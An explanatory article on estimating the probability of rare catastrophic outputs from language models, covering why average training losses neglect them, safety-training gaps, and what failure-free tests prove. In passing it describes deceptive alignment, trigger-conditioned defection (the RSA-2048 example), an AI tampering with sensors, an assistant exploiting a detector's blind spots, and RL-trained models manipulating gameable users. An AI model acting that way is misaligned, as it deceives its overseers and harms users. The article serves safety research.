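# Rare catastrophic outputs of language models: why average training losses neglect them and how to estimate their probability

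## What is to be estimated: a rare output, an input distribution and a detector

Language models are programs that continue a text, and developers train them to do so well on average. A model that performs very well on average can still produce an extremely harmful output once in several million replies. Researchers want to know how likely these rare catastrophic outputs are and how to make them less likely. Measuring their probability is hard because even a few hundred thousand runs of the model will probably not produce one. *Low-probability estimation* is the task of estimating the probability of an event that is too rare to show up in a practical number of random samples.

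*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the example of an engineering assistant. A user describes a project, and the assistant suggests an action. The assistant is powerful and nearly always helpful, but it must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as creating a doomsday device. "Catastrophic" here covers only behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It excludes lesser harms, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the assistant never suggests a catastrophic action in training, it may still be unsafe, because it will meet far more projects in use and some users will look for a request that makes it suggest one.

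### From a text to a token

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked with small models that have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and activation vectors with 512 entries each.

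At the end of the stack the model multiplies the last activation by a matrix and so gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the token's *logit*. A formula, the softmax, then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. At $T = 1$ the model uses the logits unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest logits, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The model draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

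An exponential is never zero, so at any temperature above 0 the softmax gives some probability to every token, and therefore to every reply those tokens can form. In practice, some developers cut off the least likely tokens before sampling. Without such a cutoff, a terrible reply is always possible, so the useful question is how probable it is.

### Expected loss and its gradient

Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each layer computes; write $\theta$ for all of them together. In next-token training the developer shows the model a stretch of real text $x$ and compares its prediction with the token $y$ that actually came next. The loss on that one prediction is $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The *expected loss* is the average over the data:

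$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The *gradient* of $L$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the expected loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step downhill, using a fresh batch of examples each time to estimate the slopes.

Reinforcement learning changes what the average runs over. The model writes a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a scoring rule gives the reply a reward $R(x,y)$. The expected loss is minus the average reward over prompts and over the model's own samples, and its gradient is

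$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A gradient descent step therefore makes well-rewarded replies more probable and punished ones less probable, but only for replies that the model wrote during training. Both kinds of loss are averages, so an event that happens once in a billion samples has almost no weight.

### The probability in question

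Three things define the estimation problem in Wu and Hilton's notation. $M$ is the model, a function from inputs to outputs. $\mathcal{D}$ is the *input distribution*, a formally specified source of inputs $x$. $C$ is a yes/no property of the output, equal to 1 if the output has the property and 0 if it does not. The event $C(M(x)) = 1$ is the *target event*, and the aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

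For the engineering assistant, $x$ is a project description, $M(x)$ is the suggested action, and $C$ is a *catastrophe detector*, meaning a program or a second model that labels actions as catastrophic or not.

*Naive sampling* runs the model on $n$ random inputs and counts how often $C$ outputs 1. This works if the probability is well above $1/n$. If the probability is far below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero, which doesn't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. If the assistant answers a billion requests a day, it would propose a doomsday device about once every ten days at $10^{-10}$, but only about once every 270 million years at $10^{-20}$.

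The probability depends on the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Wu and Hilton used simple distributions in which every token is drawn independently, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The definition also allows much richer distributions. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating a *red team*, people or programs that search for inputs on which a model fails, as an input distribution. Even if the team usually finds nothing, its process for producing inputs has some small probability of success, which one can try to estimate. A developer can also widen $\mathcal{D}$ by adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme case of a uniform distribution over all inputs, $\mathcal{D}$ includes every catastrophic input, though most of those inputs may look like nothing a user would type. Because of *distribution shift*,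 a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in use, an estimate that is accurate for one $\mathcal{D}$ can be badly wrong for another.

$C$ is flexible too. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the companion post to Wu and Hilton's paper, requires only that a computer can evaluate $C$. Even a vague criterion such as "the model writes buggy code" can be made computable by asking GPT-4 to reason step by step about whether the code has bugs and setting $C = 1$ if the answer ends in "YES". One then estimates the rate at which GPT-4 reports bugs, which may differ from the rate of bugs.

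### Random inputs and random outputs

The definition treats $M$ as an ordinary function: the same input always gives the same output, and chance enters only through the choice of $x$. That fits a model at temperature 0, the setting Wu and Hilton chose. At a higher temperature one input has many possible outputs, and chance enters a second time. The failure rate on a single fixed input is then

$$q(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,C(y)=1} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

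and the rate over the whole distribution is the average of $q(x)$ for $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$. At temperature 0, $q(x)$ can only be 0 or 1, so the average is simply the share of inputs that lead to a bad output.

The two readings can give different answers for the same model. Suppose the engineering assistant replies with just one of three possible tokens and computes the same logits for every project description.

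| Reply | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the standard design | 4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Ask for more detail | 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Build the doomsday device | −10 | 0.0000007 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the failure rate is zero for every input distribution, so even testing every possible input would reveal no failures. At temperature 1 each request has a failure probability of about 7 in 10 million, and the chance of at least one doomsday device in a million requests is about 52 per cent. If the model is changed so that one project description in ten million raises the third logit to 9, the failure rate over the input distribution at temperature 0 becomes $10^{-7}$, although it is still zero on all other descriptions.

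The distinction matters because an estimator has different information in the two cases. With a fixed input and a one-token reply, the softmax gives the probability directly, so no estimation is needed. With a longer reply, the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so their probabilities cannot all be added up, but the model still gives the exact probability of any particular reply. With random inputs, the ones that cause bad outputs may be anywhere in an enormous space, and the probability of drawing an input does not indicate how the model will respond to it.

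In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger made a related distinction between random unacceptability and conditional defection. In random unacceptability, a model has some low chance of failing at each step. A long training record without failures gives some protection against this if the steps in training and in use are independent draws from the same distribution. In conditional defection, the model fails only on a particular input. Hubinger's example, which he takes from Paul Christiano, is a model that misbehaves only when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No tester can write that input, but the model may still receive it one day because someone may publish the factors.

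### What the detector has to do

Nobody has built a catastrophe detector for anything like the engineering assistant. The Alignment Research Center assumes that one is available, that it has a reasonable chance of catching everything people would count as a catastrophe, and that an assistant can be useful while almost never triggering it.

A "reasonable chance" of detection is a weaker requirement than perfect detection. If the detector recognises only one doomsday device in a hundred, the estimate will be a hundred times too low, but it will still be above zero, and a dangerous assistant can still be distinguished from a harmless one. The problem is far worse if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions and the assistant can work out which ones. The assistant could then take those actions while its estimated rate of catastrophe looked as good as a safe model's.

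The detector also can't be too broad, because a useful assistant must be able to avoid triggering it. A detector that flagged every plan involving explosives would catch many weapons, but an assistant for mining engineers couldn't do its job without triggering it. ARC further assumes that it is practical for developers to run the detector during training but not on every output afterwards. Otherwise they could simply block whatever it flagged, though blocking has its own dangers in high-stakes situations where there is no safe action to fall back on.

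ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that people already trust as the detector. The weaker system would get more time than the assistant, could question it about each part of a design and run separate experiments, and would flag any part it did not understand. It might also raise false alarms, because some harmless designs might mislead it much as pictures subtly altered by an attacker cause gross errors in image classifiers. If such designs are more common than a dangerous assistant's real failures, the estimate can no longer be used to distinguish dangerous assistants from safe ones. Real failures are so rare that even a very small share of false alarms is enough to cause this. ARC concedes that it does not know how to build a detector with the two properties. It has given this problem low priority because it thinks researchers are more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying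 what to estimate, but any faults in $C$ would still affect every estimate.

### From a concern to a measurement

Before the problem was formalised, Christiano argued in posts of 2018 and 2019 that good average performance on the training distribution is too weak a guarantee for powerful systems, which should never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He looked for a standard of "acceptable" behaviour that met two conditions, quoted in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A model that always meets the standard and also earns a high average reward should be good enough, and always meeting the standard should not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable. ARC's two assumptions about the detector closely resemble these conditions.

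Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, divided alignment along the same line. They wrote that a developer wants good average performance when no single action is catastrophic, but has to avoid the worst-case failures when one can be. They proposed generating examples that make the model fail and training on them, which requires finding such examples but not knowing how common they are.

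Wu and Hilton studied a setting where they could measure the probability of a rare output directly. They simplified the target event to the model outputting a single token $t$ at temperature 0, which happens exactly when the logit of $t$ is higher than every other logit. Their transformers had one, two or four layers and were small enough to run on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and input distribution. They counted how often each token was output to get a reference value for its probability, and kept tokens with values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They could then compare these values with the estimates of a method given far less compute. The reference values are rough near $10^{-9}$, since an event with that probability occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

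Getting a checkable answer required an artificial problem. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out, whereas the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of generated text or a plan that the model carries out in the world. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets the larger aim of using facts about the learned algorithm itself to infer how often rare, unacceptable behaviours occur. It lists a way to handle real input distributions, such as the requests that ChatGPT receives, among the things still needed. No one can write these distributions down as a formula, and researchers know them only through a large collection of examples.

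## Why an average loss leaves rare outputs almost untouched

The expected loss is an average, so a failure affects it only in proportion to how often the failure happens. Suppose the training examples fall into a common group and a rare group, and the rare group makes up a share $p$ of the data. If $L_{\text{common}}$ and $L_{\text{rare}}$ are the average losses within the groups, then

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

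$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{common}} + p\,\nabla L_{\text{rare}}$$

The rare group's gradient is multiplied by $p$. If $p$ is one in a million and the average loss is 2 on common examples and 10 on rare ones, the rare group adds only 0.00001 to the expected loss $L$. Eliminating the rare group's loss would lower $L$ by about as much as reducing the loss on common examples by 0.0005 per cent. Gradient descent can also make the rare group worse. A step that raises the rare loss by 5 adds 0.000005 to $L$, so it still lowers $L$ if it reduces the average loss on common examples by slightly more than that.

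With 1,000 examples per batch, only about one batch in a thousand contains a rare example, and the other batches don't directly correct the failure. Developers can cancel the factor $p$ by weighting rare examples more heavily, but only if they have such examples. They could also cancel it by minimising the logarithm of the failure probability, because $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$, but they would need an estimate of $p$.

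### Next-token training

Suppose that in some context the token $t$ never comes next in the data, but the model gives it a probability $\varepsilon$. That leaves $1-\varepsilon$ for the other tokens, so the loss on the true token rises by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the increase is about a millionth of a nat, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. By comparison, ordinary text has up to 1.69 nats per token of unpredictability that no model could remove, according to earlier work cited in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

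The opposite mistake increases the loss far more. If the model gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a token that does come next, the loss on that prediction is 13.8 nats. Next-token training therefore raises the probability of continuations that occur in the data much faster than it lowers the probability of those that don't.

The gradient shows how slowly. At temperature 1 the loss on a true token $y$ is

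$$-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to a token's logit is $p_y - 1$ for the true token $y$ and $p_t$ for any other token $t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives $t$. If $t$ follows this context a share $f_t$ of the time, the average slope is $p_t - f_t$. For a token that never follows, $f_t = 0$, so the slope equals the token's probability, and the push to lower that probability weakens as it shrinks.

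If $t$ follows one time in a million, the slope is zero when the model's probability is also one in a million. The data that developers collect from the internet contains harmful text, and next-token training pushes the model to produce such text as often as it appears in the data.

To calculate the speed of the decline, let $\eta$ be the learning rate, the size of each gradient step. Each update on this context subtracts $\eta p$ from the token's logit. If the normaliser $\sum_j e^{z_j}$ stays fixed, $p$ is proportional to $e^{z_t}$, so

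$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 + \eta\, p_0\, t}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and $t$ now counts updates. Starting from one in a million, with a learning rate of 1, the numbers of updates are as follows.

| Probability to reach | Updates needed in this context |
|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (half the start) | 1 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 9 million |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99 million |
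| $10^{-9}$ | 999 million |

After long training, the probability hardly depends on its starting value and is about $1/(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of updates. At a learning rate of 1, the probability is about one in a billion after a billion updates, which is roughly the smallest rate that a billion random tests could detect.

Holding the normaliser fixed is a simplification that is reasonable once the common tokens' probabilities have settled near their frequencies in the data. If only one token ever follows the context, its logit keeps rising, which makes the other tokens' probabilities fall faster, but still in proportion to $1/t$.

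A real network cannot adjust each logit separately, because the same weights produce the logits for every context. Liu and colleagues studied this case with a one-layer "student" network trained to match the output probabilities of a fixed "teacher" with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the teacher's probability was spread fairly evenly. It fell only in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is training time, when nearly all the probability was on a few outputs, so halving the loss took eight times as much training.

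In this explanation, the student's weights soon line up with the teacher's and after that mainly grow. Let $\beta$ be the spread of the student's logits. When $\beta$ is large but still far below the teacher's, the loss is proportional to $1/\beta$ and its slope to $1/\beta^2$. Because $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to that slope, it is proportional to $t^{1/3}$, where $t$ is training time, and the loss falls slowly, as $t^{-1/3}$. Measured exponents were close to one third in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different stages of training, and the Olmo models behaved similarly.

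That result concerns the average loss rather than any single rare token, but the cause is similar. The slope of the loss shrinks as the probabilities approach their targets. The exponent differs from the one in the single-context calculation because the student has to fit many inputs at once, and for some of them two outputs are nearly tied. A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), extends the finding to softmaxes inside the network. Any softmax that has to produce a sharply peaked distribution can limit the whole model to the same slow rate.

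Very small probabilities also require large gaps between logits, 13.8 for odds of one to a million and 27.6 for one to a trillion. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so works against large gaps. Liu and colleagues recommend avoiding large weight decay because language models need large logits to produce peaked distributions.

### Reinforcement learning

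The simplest case in reinforcement learning is a fixed prompt and a one-token reply, where reply $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$. The average reward is $\bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$, and its slope with respect to the logit of reply $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

The slope again contains the factor $p$. Suppose ordinary replies get a reward of $+1$ and a disastrous one gets $-1$. If the disastrous reply has a probability of one in a million, the slope is about $-0.000002$. On average, its probability falls according to the same formula as before, but twice as fast because the reward gap is 2.

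The average hides how uneven the process is. The developer estimates the slope from *episodes*, each consisting of a prompt, a reply and its reward. The probability that a one-in-a-million reply never appears in a million episodes is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

If a disastrous reply has a probability of one in a million per episode, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never appears in a million episodes, and training then gets no direct signal about it. If the reply does appear, it gets a full-sized correction. At a learning rate of 1, its logit falls by about 2 and its probability by a factor of about 7.4, so the next appearance takes about 7.4 million episodes on average.

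The probabilities of replies that the model doesn't write still change a little, because all the probabilities must add up to one. When the model writes a different reply with reward $R$, and the developer compares $R$ with a baseline $b$ (usually the average reward), the logit of an unwritten reply changes by $-\eta (R-b)\,p$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the unwritten reply's probability. This change doesn't depend on the unwritten reply's content, so the logits of a catastrophic reply and an excellent one with the same probability would change by the same amount.

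Real training runs can be short. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. Each run had 600 prompts with five replies each, or 3,000 replies in total. A reply with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one run in 330.

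A theorem from 2023 extends the argument to longer replies and to all the weights of the network. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient of the average reward $V(x;\theta)$ on an input $x$ has a size of at most

$$6\,N\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

for rewards between $-1$ and $1$. Here $N$ is the length of the reply in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's replies. With the rewards above and one disaster in a million, $\sigma$ is 0.002. The bound is much looser than the exact one-token formula, but it covers any network that ends in a softmax, and the researchers proved a similar bound for PPO, a widely used training method.

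Razin and colleagues mainly studied the reverse problem, where the model almost always writes poor replies and rarely a good one. Three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined contained many inputs with this problem, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. Raising the learning rate didn't help enough, and neither did the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch, because an input with almost no variation in reward still contributes almost nothing compared with the rest of the batch.

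A short phase of supervised training on good replies worked best. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 per cent of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. This fits the slope $p_y - 1$ from next-token training, which is close to -1 when a desired token is improbable. Training does not push down an already improbable undesired token as strongly.

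Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that common alignment methods and rare-event sampling share this kind of objective. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible model multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the reply's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is a standard result that Wu and Hilton also use. With a reward gap of 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the disaster's probability relative to ordinary replies falls to about 14 per cent of its original value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it falls to about two billionths. Even perfect training on this objective would therefore leave the disaster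 with some probability.

### Can training on common cases fix rare ones?

The main objection to this argument is that a network uses the same weights for every input. Training a model to refuse a thousand requests for weapons may well teach it to refuse one it has never seen. A rare failure could therefore become much rarer without ever appearing in training.

The objection can be made precise. Let $y'$ be a bad reply to a rare input $x'$. A small gradient step on the common examples changes the logarithm of its probability by about

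$$\Delta \ln p_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \nabla L_{\text{common}} \cdot \nabla \ln p_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The dot denotes the inner product of two gradients. It is positive when they point in broadly similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A positive inner product here means that training on common examples makes the bad reply less probable.

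This expression has no factor $p$, which makes the objection strong. If each step lowers the logarithm by 0.001, then 10,000 steps lower the probability by a factor of about 22,000, however small it was at the start. This can happen when the rare failure depends on the same internal computations as the behaviour in training. An oddly worded request for a weapon may produce much the same activations as a plain one, so learning to refuse the plain request also affects how the model responds to the odd one. Safety training seems to work largely this way. Dorman and colleagues write that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models and become improbable only through later training and guardrails.

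But the expected loss does not determine the inner product. Two networks can have the same loss on every common example and respond differently to a rare one. The effect of training on common examples also weakens as training succeeds, because $\nabla L_{\text{common}}$ shrinks towards zero, and the probability of the rare failure then stays at whatever value it has reached.

In the worst case, the inner product is zero throughout. Suppose some of the network's weights affect the output only when a particular trigger is present, as in Hubinger's example of a model that misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048. On every other input the gradient for those weights is zero, so training on ordinary examples would never change them, however long it continued.

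Safety training can be uneven. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful reply to individual requests and found that it often stays low but non-zero in safety-tuned models. They then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, rather than prompts designed to trick the models being tested.

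For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28 on its own worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have judged both models very safe on this question.

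These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording makes less difference. The researchers couldn't check the smallest estimates by naive sampling, but they confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies after fewer samples. The study has no estimates from before safety training, so it can't show how much training lowered each probability. Its results do show that a very low failure rate on one request is weak evidence about another request with nearly the same meaning.

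Such differences matter because a failure that is rare in training can become common in use. Besides users who search for failures, Wu and Hilton name *goal misgeneralisation* as a possible cause, in which a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training inputs.

A harder case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it suspects that it is in training. On those inputs, its outputs can be identical to a harmless model's, so both models get the same loss. The Alignment Research Center expects that even a very capable deceptive model would sometimes misjudge whether it was in training. Those mistakes would provide a direct training signal, but if they are very rare, the signal is again multiplied by $p$.

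In earlier work on an AI that guards a diamond, the Alignment Research Center worried that a thief, or the AI itself, could tamper with the sensors so that the diamond still appeared safe. The developers would have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. The centre considered several training methods that it hoped would generalise to such cases, but concluded that they wouldn't always do so. It now suggests estimating the probability of detectable tampering directly and training the system to lower it.

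### How training can keep or create failures

The inner product can also be negative, in which case training on common examples makes a rare failure more probable. Reinforcement learning can do the same more directly if the scoring rule mistakenly rewards the failure. The sign in the earlier formula then flips. If a harmful reply earns $\delta$ more than the average, its probability while still small is about

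$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - \eta\,\delta\,p_0\,t}$$

This stays almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Infrequent sampling of a rare reply now protects the model for a while, because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a harmful strategy that the model never tries.

Eshuijs and colleagues found evidence of such a buffer. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in simulated conversations, rewarding them for predicted user satisfaction. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward advice that pleased them now but harmed them later. They measured how much more harmful the models' behaviour became towards gameable users than towards the others.

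The 4-billion-parameter model, one of five Qwen1.5 models, showed no increase in harmful behaviour during the first half of training. The harm then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have suppressed the behaviour until further training overcame it. The curve resembles the formula, but it comes from one model, and the score measured the severity of harmful replies rather than the probability of a rare one.

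The buffer depends on how the developer selects replies for training. In an earlier setup, other researchers had the model write 160 replies per round and trained it on the ten best and ten worst. A single unlikely harmful reply could enter training this way if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the buffer holds when a model learns from its own samples, but that training on replies from other sources bypasses it.

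Larger models were not consistently safer. When the model acted as a therapist, larger models exploited users less, with a correlation of $-0.84$ between size and harmful exploitation. Larger models exploited users more when a general assistant gave advice on risky behaviour ($+0.81$) and in political conversations ($+0.72$). The researchers traced the reversal to details such as the role the prompt gave the model and whether the model had to infer which users were gameable. Scores on most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful.

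Consistency training can also preserve failures. It favours replies that agree with the model's other replies to the same prompt, for example by filtering the model's outputs and training on the ones that remain. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) analyses such methods as procedures that change the distribution of replies and can therefore change the rate of misaligned ones. For example, a method might take the majority vote among three replies. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the majority is bad only 2.8 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 60 per cent, the majority is bad 64.8 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reduces failures on most prompts but increases them on a rare prompt where the model usually fails, and the average over all prompts could still improve.

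Models that rarely comply with harmful requests after safety training may also respond differently to later training, even if their compliance rates are nearly identical. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared direct safety training with safety training after earlier exposure to harmful material, using models with 0.5 billion parameters. After safety training, the two versions complied with 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of harmful requests. After a further update with 200 harmful examples, the rates were 18.5 and 25.4 per cent. These are averages over three runs of a very small model, and few ordinary users would retrain a model on harmful examples.

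### The 2022 study of distorted tail probabilities

Researchers had already asked whether language models assign the right probabilities to rare text, though not harmful text in particular. This is hard to test on a real language because nobody knows the true probabilities of its sentences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore created an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its outputs as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of every sequence.

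They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. Some of the new models were transformers like GPT-2, and others were LSTMs, an older type of network. For each test sequence $x$ they calculated the error

$$\ln p_{\text{model}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

which is negative when the model underestimates the sequence. Both kinds of network underestimated most of the test sequences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. By about the fifth pass through the training data, a medium-sized GPT-2 gave almost exactly the right probabilities to the sequences it had trained on, but it still underestimated the test sequences. More data helped only up to a point. With 30 million training sequences the errors were smaller, but for most of the distribution they had stopped improving.

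Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of this error over sequences from the true language is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is negative for any imperfect model. It is more informative that the error grew with rarity and that the missing probability went somewhere unexpected.

The researchers looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave many of the 15 million resulting sequences more probability than they had in the true language, but it did not overestimate the most common sequences. The missing probability had therefore gone to ill-formed text, where any single sequence adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

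The researchers acknowledge that an artificial language from a GPT-2 model is probably less structured than a human language. It should also be easier than English for another GPT-2 to learn, so the errors on real text could be larger. The main findings held when the researchers changed how they generated the artificial language, but the models did worse on languages with more predictable next tokens. The worse performance agrees with the later finding by Liu and colleagues that networks learn peaked distributions slowly, though neither study tested the connection directly.

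Most later work on rare outputs, including that of Angell and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues, estimates how probable an output is under a given model, without comparing it with a true language. This estimate is more useful to a developer worried about harm, because the acceptable probability of a catastrophic reply is close to zero however often it appears in human text. The 2022 result from LeBrun and colleagues also doesn't carry over directly to catastrophic replies. Their random edits produced mostly nonsense, whereas a working plan for a weapon is well-formed text, whose probability they found models tend to underestimate.

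## Setting a failure-rate target, and what a test without failures proves

A developer's target for the probability of a catastrophic reply depends on how often people use the model and how much harm one failure does. If users send $N$ queries and each fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ means about 1,000 failures a day, which might be acceptable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a weapon. If each failure does harm $H$ and the developer will accept a total expected harm of $B$, the target is $p = B/(NH)$, so a failure that does a thousand times more harm needs a target a thousand times lower.

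The relevant risk for a catastrophe is the chance that it happens at least once, $1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$. This chance is close to $Np$ only while $Np$ is well below 1.

Civil aviation has a target of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered it reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying about 100 million hours in 30 years, would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An assistant that answers a billion queries a day for ten years handles 3.65 trillion queries, so keeping the chance at 10 per cent requires a far lower failure rate per query.

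| What the developer accepts, at a billion queries a day | Highest failure rate per query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 failures a day | $10^{-6}$ |
| One failure a day | $10^{-9}$ |
| One failure a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| A 10 per cent chance of any failure in ten years | $2.9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The target also needs a suitable unit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. A language model's risk can be just as uneven. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and the model never fails on the rest. An overall target of $10^{-9}$ per query then allows a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ on the dangerous queries, and testing only those takes 10,000 times fewer trials. This reduction assumes that ordinary queries never cause a failure, which the smaller test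 doesn't check.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent queries from the input distribution and sees no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of this clean result is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The developer can reject any value of $p$ that would have made a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The boundary is where $e^{-np} = 0.05$, so

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

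If a model produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim that the rate is below $10^{-6}$, a test therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, and for $10^{-9}$ it needs about three billion. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. A model with a failure rate above $3/n$ has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, but that doesn't mean a model that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If a developer repeats the test with fresh queries until the model passes, the 5 per cent limit no longer holds, because even a bad model will eventually pass.

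A model must also have a true failure rate far below the claimed one to be likely to pass. In a test of three million queries, a model with a true rate of $10^{-7}$ has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, its rate must be about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 60 times lower than the claimed $10^{-6}$. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

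Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for what will happen next. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the probability of getting through another $t$ trials after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A test without failures therefore gives an even chance that another test of the same length will also have none. After three million trials without a failure, the chance of getting through the next billion queries without one is only about 0.3 per cent. Strong prior evidence of safety would justify a higher figure, but nearly all of the confidence would come from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will achieve it.

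### The error of a measured rate

When a test does produce failures, naive sampling estimates the rate as $k/n$, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. The variance of $k$ is $np(1-p)$, so the standard deviation of $k/n$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

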